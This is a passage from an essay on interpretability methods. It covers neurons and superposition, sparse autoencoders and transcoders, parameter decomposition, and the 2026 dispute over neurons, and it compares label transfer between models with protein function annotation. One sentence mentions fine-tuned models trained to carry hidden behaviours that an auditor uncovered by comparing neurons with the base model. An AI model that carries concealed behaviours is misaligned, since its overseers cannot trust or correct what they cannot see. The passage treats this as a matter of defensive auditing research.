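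Neural networks have divisions too, such as layers, attention heads and neurons, but engineers choose these before training, which then uses them in whatever way lowers the error. A function may belong to one of these divisions or be spread across many.

### Neurons and superposition

The neuron is the obvious candidate because finding it requires no fitting. The network's arithmetic also gives some reason to choose it. If a layer computed only weighted sums, one could mix its outputs, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights and get the same answers, so the individual neurons would have no special status. The max(0, …) step prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately.

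Many neurons, however, respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed the explanation that most of the field adopted. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120° from the others. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a max(0, …) step sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both appear at half strength. The scheme works well when the features rarely occur together.

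A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but two random directions in it typically overlap by only about 1/√768, or 4%. Many thousands of features could therefore share the space with little interference between any two. If a network stores features this way in its neurons, each neuron takes part in many features, so listing what makes it fire does not explain any of them.

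Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term "superposition" for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A layer with two neurons and two features has a dimension for each feature, but if it represents them along the diagonals, each neuron will respond to both. Rotating the axes is enough to separate them.

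Early surveys found few interpretable neurons. Cammarata describes two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less understandable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

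### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector *x* and rewrites it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ, where *f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ)

Each *d* is a direction, one item in the dictionary, and each *f* is how strongly that item is present. The *e*'s and *c*'s determine when an item switches on, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts all of these to bring the reconstruction close to *x* while using few items at a time. To limit the number of items, some versions penalise the sum of the *f*'s, and others, called TopK, keep only the *k* largest. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, used more items than the layer had neurons, in the belief that the layer was in superposition.

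A transcoder has the same form, but it usually takes the activations entering an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the ones leaving it, so it can replace the layer's calculation (nuppal, 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*). In a cross-layer transcoder, each item also adds to the output of later layers.

The main argument for dictionaries is that many of their items are easy to recognise, even in models whose neurons had seemed unreadable. But the reconstruction is never exact. One way to measure the effect of the error is to insert the reconstruction into the network and see how much the loss rises. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

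In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argued that researchers were underrating this damage by reporting it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder to make as a model gets better. He estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that such conversions are hard to do properly, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway. That may be right for finding things to investigate, but it is a weaker defence when someone claims to have explained how a model gets its answers, since the missing part could contribute much to those answers.

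Another problem is feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one item for dogs, while a larger one has separate items for poodles, dogs in snow and dogs in insurance claims. Splitting lets the larger dictionary use fewer items at a time, even if the network has only one mechanism for dogs. In the extreme case, a dictionary could be a lookup table with a separate item for every example in its training data, and we would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

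Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 items, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Older autoencoders that penalise the sum of the *f*'s were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a practical way of dividing up activations and shouldn't be treated as the list of features the model truly uses.

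Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the result look less bad. They estimated, for each item, how likely a similar one was to reappear in another run. The stable items carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable items mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but groups of them covered the same few dimensions from run to run. Suppose, for example, that a network stores the time of day as a position in a plane. Different pairs of axes can describe the plane equally well, so each run may pick a different pair. The real unit would then be the plane, and labeling one axis "late afternoon" would only describe an arbitrary choice made in that run.

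In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether directions have fixed meanings. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to the model's activations. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third. These results show that the later layers can treat a doubled signal as a different signal, which a dictionary item with one label and a variable strength can't express. But the directions were trained to behave this way, so the results don't show that the directions a model normally uses do the same.

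Even if the features were perfect, the connections between them could be misleading. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them, which wrongly suggests that the connection has a function.

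### Pieces of the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up the weights themselves. They object to transcoders because a wider network with a different design can learn to do things the original doesn't do. Their parts add up to the original weights, so they always stay within the original design.

They start from the fact that any weight matrix *W* is a sum of rank-one matrices:

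*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

A rank-one matrix computes a single number, *v*·*x*, which measures how strongly the incoming activations *x* point along *v*, and outputs *u* multiplied by that number. So *v* determines what the matrix reads, and *u* what it writes. A weight matrix can be split into more of these rank-one pieces than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

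The same matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be split into one piece for each row, or into a matrix full of 2s plus a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sums are exact, and all four pieces have rank one. To narrow the choice, Bushnaq and colleagues require four properties.

**Parameter faithfulness** means the pieces add up to the network's weights. An extra matrix holds any difference between their sum and the weights, and training pushes this matrix towards zero.

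**Minimality** means that as few pieces as possible matter on any one input. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, uses the original network's activations to give each piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises high values of *g*, where 0 means that the piece can be removed at that token without affecting the output and 1 means that it has to stay.

**Mechanistic faithfulness** means that any set of pieces containing the important ones reproduces the original output. This is stricter than requiring only that the output survive removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so mechanistic faithfulness counts both as important. It also rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example.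 Each piece would give the right answer alone, but they would interfere with one another when several were switched on together.

To enforce the requirement, training multiplies each piece by a number between its *g* and 1, and penalises any change in the network's predictions. An important piece therefore stays fully on, while an unimportant one can be anywhere from off to fully on. There are too many combinations to try them all. Random sampling can easily miss the few that do serious damage, so Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the worst combination by repeatedly adjusting the multipliers in the direction that increases the error. This adversarial ablation gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

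**Simplicity** means that each piece contains as little machinery as possible. Rank one doesn't guarantee this, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. VPD therefore adds an extra penalty for pieces that matter often. For a piece with importance 1 on *s* tokens, this penalty is proportional to *s* log₂(1 + *s*). By this formula, a piece that does two unrelated jobs on 100 tokens each has a penalty of about 1,530, while two separate pieces have a total penalty of about 1,332, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty. If both halves of a mechanism are needed on all 200 tokens, splitting it doubles the penalty.

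Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors, and divided the other 24 into pieces. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. Processing a token required 205 of these on average. Many had recognisable triggers, such as forms of "to be" or words about time. In the attention layers, most pieces spread over several attention heads, which suggests that a head is often the wrong unit. The team then traced circuits through the pieces and edited one by hand.

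The original model's loss was 2.71, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 15 for the right token. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, or roughly 1 in 20. The original model had reached that range after 8–12% of its training. This is similar to the only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found, which was 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own result covers a whole model, though a much smaller one.

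The adversarial results are mixed. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of pieces to remove, predictions shifted moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83 (a measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, equal to 0 when they match). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore wreck the model when removed in the right proportions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up many tiny effects from idle parts of the network, but they admit they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

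In a first comparison with transcoders, VPD did less damage for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. That comparison was arguably unfair, because VPD had been trained to match the network's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When the transcoders were retrained on the final output, VPD no longer did better overall. But the retrained transcoders depended heavily on the conditions of their training. Some had learned from the original network's clean activations, and others from activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders.

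| Replacement for the MLP layers | Rise in loss under training conditions | Rise in loss under the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

If a transcoder works only when neighbouring transcoders produce their usual errors, it has learned to correct those errors. Its features then partly describe the replacement model, and an interpreter could easily mistake them for parts of the original network.

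VPD also showed little feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost every item available. When the researchers compared small dictionaries with ones eight times as large, they found more than one close match for 57% of the items in one small transcoder and 2.7% of the pieces in the small VPD dictionary.

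Repeated runs agreed less well. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its nearest counterpart in another run and measured how closely their directions aligned, where 1 means they were identical. With the usual training, transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. VPD's reading and writing directions scored about 0.5. Its whole pieces scored 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The team suspects that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a VPD piece is one of several acceptable descriptions, and conclusions shouldn't depend much on its exact boundaries.

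VPD may also struggle with bigger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. They gave an AI judge four examples that activated a piece and one that belonged to another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and their method scored 0.62. The test was run by a rival team and covered only one matrix in each of three models, so it may understate what VPD could do with more tuning. Their method also leaves out the ablation requirement, which they found had mixed or negative effects. VPD used that requirement to guard against lookup tables, and a high readability score can't replace it.

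### The dispute over neurons in 2026

All this effort assumes that neurons are unusable as parts. Cammarata argues in an essay that they were usable all along, and that the classic evidence against them, including some that Cammarata helped publish in *Zoom In*, was mistaken.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. Cammarata didn't see them pack unrelated things together, as superposition predicts for a network short of space. *Zoom In* had also described a circuit that spread a car feature across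 a set of dog neurons, seemingly to store it for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

Cammarata gives a rough count for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in these models can have negative or positive activations, and the essay treats the two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

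Much therefore depends on what counts as "related". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who has watched the neuron develop can see the connection, but a rater who sees only the final list could probably invent a connection between many pairs of triggers. For the count to be convincing, raters would also need to judge made-up pairs without knowing which pairs are real.

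In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in November. They work at the interpretability company Goodfire, as do Cammarata and several of VPD's authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest.

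They also tested written descriptions of neurons. An AI judge could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activations token by token from the description and put them into the model. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. AI agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions only summarised a few examples.

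Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Each time a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so a neuron with a strange mixture of triggers may still make a consistent contribution. One neuron, for example, adds "John" in two unrelated facts. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This result does not show whether the same contribution can mean different things on different occasions. In Part 2, they found that neurons chosen for the purpose generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering a model with chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

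The objection with the most data behind it concerns model size. In a forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token. In every family of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

| Family | Sizes in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
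|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap arises because they didn't count their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. If it is counted, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups of similar ones. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

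These counts don't refute Cammarata, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have one clear function. But nobody can follow that many neurons at once, so to explain the model an interpreter would still have to group them, and would again have to decide how to choose the parts.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, thinks that networks near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. In the VPD test model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while the four MLP layers have 12,288 neurons between them, so the pressure to share space is much greater in the stream. Compressing features everywhere would also create too much noise. In 768 dimensions, 100 random directions active at once would disturb the reading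 of another feature by about √100 × 4%, or 40% of its strength. Linsefors doubts that correcting such errors would be worthwhile.

Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer MLP pieces in use than there are neurons. This is suggestive because the method could have found more. But VPD's important pieces recover only 8–12% of the model's training, and the count could omit rare mechanisms. If Linsefors is right, interpreters can use neurons as parts of the MLP layers, but will still need a different unit for the residual stream.

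### Telling a real part from a product of the method

Biologists trust domains because unrelated tests locate them in the same places. The equivalent tests for networks currently give conflicting results. Ordinary transcoders find similar items from run to run but split them when the dictionary grows, whereas VPD's pieces hardly split but change more between runs. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two runs of the same method share its assumptions and can repeat the same mistake. It would be stronger evidence if two methods built on different assumptions, such as VPD and a dictionary, independently picked out the same part.

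Neurons need a different test, because reading the same network twice always gives the same neurons. One could retrain the network from another random start and see whether a neuron with the same triggers and output appears, much as biologists look for a domain in other proteins. Another test is to move a part. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, a little like a domain that still binds its partner in a new protein.

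Inheritance is harder to imitate in neural networks. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers defining a circuit as a set of parts that training keeps or discards together, but finds that the predictions depend heavily on what one counts as a circuit and as its environment. Evolution copies domains into new proteins, where biologists can see them apart from their old neighbours. Ordinary training never copies a piece of one network into another, so researchers would have to separate the parts themselves.

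The most useful evidence about a part would come from conditions that were not used to find it. An interpreter could write down what the part does, then have someone else choose new inputs and combinations of other parts to remove. If the description still predicts what the part contributes, it probably describes the network. If it holds only for the kinds of text and ablation used in fitting, the part may be an artifact of the method, as happened with the transcoders that had learned to correct the errors of neighbouring transcoders.

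## Inferring function from resemblance to a known case

Biologists usually infer a protein's function from its resemblance to a protein whose function is already known, rather than from its structure alone. They assume that the new protein does much the same as the known one. Most of the functional labels in protein databases come from comparisons like this. Ward, Erdin and colleagues (2008), in *De-Orphaning the Structural Proteome through Reciprocal Comparison of Evolutionarily Important Structural Features*, reported that computational methods had supplied 98% of the 26 million labels in UniProt, a large database of protein sequences.

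Interpretability researchers could save a lot of work in the same way if they could recognise a part of a new network as one already explained in another network. Whether this is possible depends on why comparison works for proteins and how it fails.

### From a match to a label

The search normally begins with the sequence. A program such as BLAST aligns the new protein with every sequence in a database and scores each alignment, giving full credit for identical residues and some credit for chemically similar ones. It reports an E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance in a search of that size. Lee, de Beer and colleagues (2011), in *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG*, set their limit at 0.01, so chance would produce such a match about once in a hundred searches. To find more distant relatives, they also used PSI-BLAST, which builds a profile of the residues found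 at each position in the first round of matches, then searches again with that profile, giving more weight to positions that hardly vary.

Two proteins can keep the same fold long after their sequences have diverged. *Protein structure based prediction of catalytic residues* (Fajardo and Fiser, 2013) puts the average sequence identity between structurally related proteins at 8–9%, barely above the 5 or 6% that two random sequences share. Biologists therefore also compare folds, using programs that superimpose a new structure on known ones and measure how closely the chains match.

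A still more local comparison uses a template, a handful of residues in a fixed arrangement, such as those that catalyse a reaction in an active site. The ProFunc server, which Lee and colleagues used, can make templates even from a protein of unknown function. It breaks the structure into several hundred groups of three neighbouring residues and searches known structures for the same residues in the same arrangement. For each match, it superimposes the two proteins on those three residues and scores how well the surroundings match.

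The biologist then copies the label. For an enzyme, this is often an EC number, a code of four numbers that describe the reaction more and more narrowly. The closer the match, the more of the code the biologist can copy. According to Fajardo and Fiser, when 30–40% of the residues are identical, only the first three numbers are reliable, and they are correct about 90% of the time.

Local comparison can suggest a protein's function when sequence searches give no clue, as it did for BC2332, a protein from the food-poisoning bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. ProFunc's templates matched it with high confidence to the catalytic part of diphtheria toxin, and more weakly to toxins from two other bacteria. The matching residues included ones known to catalyze the reaction in those toxins, and they lay where the toxins bind their target. From this resemblance alone, Lee and colleagues concluded that BC2332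 probably has a very similar function and may be another toxin, a hypothesis that a laboratory could test.

Some methods don't explicitly compare a protein with a known one. A few dock candidate molecules into the active site to predict the reaction. Sanderson, Bileschi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a protein's functional label directly from its sequence (*ProteInfer, deep neural networks for protein functional inference*). But such a network learns from proteins that already have labels, so it can learn the errors in those labels.

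### Structures without functions

Biologists traditionally solved a protein's structure because they already knew it did something interesting. In structural genomics, they solved structures before knowing what the proteins did. From 2000, the US Protein Structure Initiative solved structures in bulk, and chose many of its targets because they looked unlike any protein of known structure. This made it an unusually hard test of whether people can infer a protein's function from its structure.

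The functions of many of the structures remained unknown for years. Ward and colleagues reported that in May 2007, over a third of the nearly 4,400 structural genomics entries in the Protein Data Bank carried labels such as "hypothetical" or "unknown function". Fajardo and Fiser found that 1,681 of the initiative's 5,736 structures, or 29%, were still functionally uncharacterised in April 2012.

The record of the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, one of the initiative's four large centres, looks much better. By March 2010 it had released 1,165 structures of 1,118 target proteins, and Lee and colleagues could assign some function to 93% of the targets. They sorted the targets by how strong the evidence for their function was.

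| Status | Share of targets | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 31% | A detailed label in a database |
| Putative | 48% | Membership of a protein family whose description names a function |
| Possible | 14% | A label copied from a similar sequence, with no family to support it |
| Unknown | 7% | Sequence comparison gave no clue |

The word "known" overstates the evidence here. Only 2% of the targets had a Gene Ontology label backed by the best grade of evidence, such as an experiment, so the 93% is mostly a count of proteins that resemble something with a label. ProFunc suggested functions for all 78 unknowns, but it rated only one suggestion as certain and 17 as probable.

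### How often the copied label is wrong

In *Local Function Conservation in Sequence and Structure Space*, Weinhold, Sander and colleagues (2008) measured the errors by hiding each protein's labels in turn and predicting them from its nearest neighbour. They used 3,449 single-domain proteins with known labels, selected from 7,290 protein domains, no two of which were more than 40% identical.

The copied labels were right 62% of the time with either of two sequence-based similarity measures, and 55% and 51% of the time with two structure-based ones. Even among the closest matches, at most 83% were right. The test set left out close relatives, so these rates apply to hard cases and overstate the errors in everyday annotation. Some apparent errors may also be real functions that nobody had recorded yet.

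Structure did worse than sequence, likely because comparing whole folds gives every part of the chain similar weight, while a sequence profile gives extra weight to the positions that evolution has conserved, which often include the active site.

Weinhold and colleagues improved the predictions by accounting for how consistent function is among similar proteins. For each known protein, they used its 200 nearest neighbours to estimate how fast the chance of sharing a given function falls as similarity decreases. A moderate match in a neighbourhood where every protein has the same function can then count for more than a close match in a mixed one. Of the predictions that scored highest on this measure, 90–95% were right.

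Wrong labels also spread, because someone may find a mislabeled protein in a later search and copy its label to another protein. If each copy is right nine times in ten, a label that has been copied five times is right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A hundred database entries that agree may all go back to one experiment or one error. Fajardo and Fiser cite estimates that between 5% and 40% of enzyme labels are wrong, depending on the genome.

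A database entry mislabelled a protein from *Mycobacterium avium* as an enoyl-CoA hydratase, an enzyme that adds water to a fragment of a fatty acid. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2013), in *Protein function annotation with Structurally Aligned Local Sites of Activity (SALSAs)*, compared the protein with a real enoyl-CoA hydratase at nine positions in the active site. The match scored only 22% of the maximum, and the protein lacked two of the residues that catalyse the reaction. It scored 60% over seven positions against a β-diketone hydrolase, an enzyme with a different function. All three proteins belong to the same superfamily, so general resemblance couldn't have distinguished between the two functions.

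Ward and colleagues caught many false matches simply by searching in both directions. They made a six-residue template from the unknown protein and looked for it in known ones, then made templates from the known proteins and looked for those in the unknown one. In a test on 49 enzymes, the first search alone gave 33 predictions, of which 28 were right. When they accepted only matches found both ways, they got 30 predictions, all of them right. On a set of 1,218 enzymes, the accuracy was 92%. But the method often gives no answer, and only 320 of 2,935 unlabelled structural genomics proteins received a prediction.

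### One fold with many functions, one function with many folds

The TIM barrel is the best-known example of how a shared fold can mislead about function. In this fold, eight strands of the chain form a ring like the staves of a barrel, with helices packed around the outside. The active site usually sits at one end of the barrel, among the loops that join strands to helices. Evolution can alter those loops without disturbing the barrel, so proteins with this fold can catalyze very different reactions. Wang and colleagues note that the TIM barrel and another common fold, the Rossmann fold, each have more than 50 functions.

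Wang and Samudrala (2006), in *Automated functional classification of experimental and predicted protein structures*, used superfamilies, groups of proteins that probably share an ancestor, as a rough proxy for function. Only 11% of folds contained more than one superfamily, but those folds accounted for 46% of all domains. Wang and Samudrala then examined 86 difficult proteins that prediction programs had correctly assigned to one of these folds. For 26 of them, the closest known structure belonged to the wrong superfamily. Today's programs predict structures far better, but that alone wouldn't fix these cases, because the older programs had already identified the right fold.

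Local comparison often helps. Wang and colleagues examined five enzymes that carry out the same step in making the building blocks of RNA. All five are TIM barrels, and most pairs of them share only 6–30% of their residues. Yet at eight positions in the active site, four of the five have the same residues and the fifth differs at one. A malaria-parasite protein tentatively labeled as having this function matched at seven of the eight. None of the seven other kinds of site they examined in related barrels showed the same pattern, so the label is very probably right.

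Unrelated proteins can also arrive at the same function through convergent evolution, so a lack of resemblance doesn't rule out a shared function. Subtilisin, from bacteria, and chymotrypsin, from animal digestive systems, have unrelated folds, but both cut other proteins using the same three residues in the same arrangement. *Quantitative Comparison of Catalytic Mechanisms and Overall Reactions in Convergently Evolved Enzymes* (Almonacid, Yera and colleagues, 2010) reports that an earlier survey found unrelated enzymes in 110 of 169 classes of reaction. Only 26 of those 110 classes had at least two unrelated enzymes with equivalent active sites.

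Almonacid and colleagues compared enzyme reactions step by step, listing which chemical bonds form and break. Out of 95 pairs of unrelated enzymes with the same first three EC numbers, only 42 had significantly similar overall reactions, and about a third of those had converged on the same mechanism. So two enzymes can share these numbers without working the same way, and a protein that resembles no known protein-cutting enzyme may still cut proteins.

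### Why resemblance is informative

Comparison works as well as it does because similar proteins inherit their similarity from a common ancestor. Suppose two unrelated sequences of 100 residues have a one-in-twenty chance of matching at each position. They would match at about five positions, and the probability of 40 or more matches is below one in 10²⁵. Search programs make chance matches somewhat more likely by shifting the sequences and inserting gaps, but a match that good still almost certainly means that the two proteins share an ancestor.

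Descent alone wouldn't preserve a function, though, because mutations keep arising. Those that damage a needed active site tend to die out because the organisms that carry them leave fewer offspring. If two distantly related proteins have the same active-site residues while most of the rest of their sequence has changed, selection has probably preserved that site for the same function. The main exception is gene duplication, after which one copy of the gene can take on a new function while the other keeps the old one.

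For networks, then, it matters whether two models inherited their parts from a common source and whether anything has since kept those parts doing the same job.

### Models with a common parent

Fine-tuning copies a trained base model's weights and trains the copy further, usually on much less data. The fine-tuned model is almost literally a descendant of the base model, and its descent is easier to trace than a protein's. The 500th neuron in layer 10 of the fine-tuned model comes from the 500th neuron in layer 10 of the base model, so matching them doesn't require an alignment program.

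Several results suggest that the parts keep much of their function. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its original in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining. Researchers had trained some of these models to have hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find them.

Other researchers have compared where functions are located in related models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) examines "value neurons", which track a model's estimate of how well it will do on a problem. The positions of these neurons overlapped more than expected by chance across models fine-tuned from the same base. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports similar consistency for channels, the individual numbers in an activation vector, in models derived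 from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. However, matching positions are only indirect evidence about function.

Switching neurons off gives more direct evidence. In *CRANE* (2026), researchers found neurons in the base version of Llama 2 7B that its performance in particular languages depended on, then switched off the same neurons in the chat version without repeating the search there. The chat model's performance in the target language fell, most clearly for Vietnamese, but the results varied, and the neurons had kept only part of their influence.

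*NEX* (2026) describes a transplant of neurons between two versions of the same model, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The researchers scored the reasoning model's neurons by whether their activity accompanied productive exploration of a problem, then copied the high-scoring neurons' weights into the instruction-following model. Accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by 7.8 percentage points in a model with 8 billion parameters and by 2.0 points in one with 32 billion. Copying the neurons with negative scores lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. The high-scoring neurons evidently worked in the instruction-following model, so the rest of that model must still have supplied roughly the inputs they needed and used their outputs in a similar way. But the neurons were copied as a group, so the experiment provides little evidence about what any one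 of them does.

An unchanged part is weaker evidence of usefulness in a fine-tuned network than in a protein. Mutations affect needed and unneeded residues alike, so a residue that stays the same over a long time has probably been useful. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if doing so lowers the error on the new data, so a weight that plays no role in processing that data may stay almost the same. An unchanged neuron may therefore be one that the fine-tuned model still relies on, or one that the new data didn't involve. A neuron's function can also change while its weights stay the same, if earlier layers start sending it different inputs. The label from the base model is a good first guess, but an interpreter still needs to check that the neuron does the same thing in the fine-tuned model.

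### Models trained separately

Two models trained from different random starting weights have no common ancestor, even if the rest of their training is identical. Matching their neurons by position is pointless, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers have to match neurons by what they do instead.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in another over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or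 making the model's prediction more or less certain. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training. They were more likely to stay universal late in training than earlier, and least likely to in the middle layers.

A figure of 1–5% would make label transfer nearly useless, but it may understate how much the models have in common. A search for one-to-one matches misses a function that is performed by a single neuron in one model and by several in another. This would happen with Cammarata's retrained image classifiers, where the smaller networks had one neuron for all cars and the larger ones had several for particular kinds of car.

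Comparing learned features is more encouraging than comparing neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that features were largely universal between models. However, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model could share only 30% of their features. A mismatch between two models' features may therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

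At a coarser level, separately trained models look more alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* compares four small models with different random starts, using maps of how their components respond to different kinds of token. The large-scale layout of the maps was very similar in all four, though there were some unexplained differences.

Their outputs converge too, but unevenly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that such models' predictions first become more alike during training, then diverge sharply, and then slowly converge again. The smaller models never completed the last stage. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Two models can still make the same predictions by different means, just as unrelated enzymes can carry out similar reactions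 by different mechanisms.

If two models have no common ancestor, a resemblance between them must come from something else they share, such as training data or architecture, or from the task having only a few good solutions. Chemistry seems to limit the solutions in this way for subtilisin and chymotrypsin. Where solutions are limited, finding the same part in a second network is a reason to expect the same function. Nobody yet knows how many good solutions most language tasks have.

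Some tasks can be done by more than one circuit. A well-studied example is completing a sentence like "When Ana and Ben went out, Ben gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ana". GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that differ in their training data and in some details of their design, can both do this task. Earlier work found that they use different circuits, and that the circuit is consistent within each family.

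### Testing for the same algorithm

Researchers got that result by tracing the circuits one by one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models carry out the same algorithm without having to say what the algorithm is.
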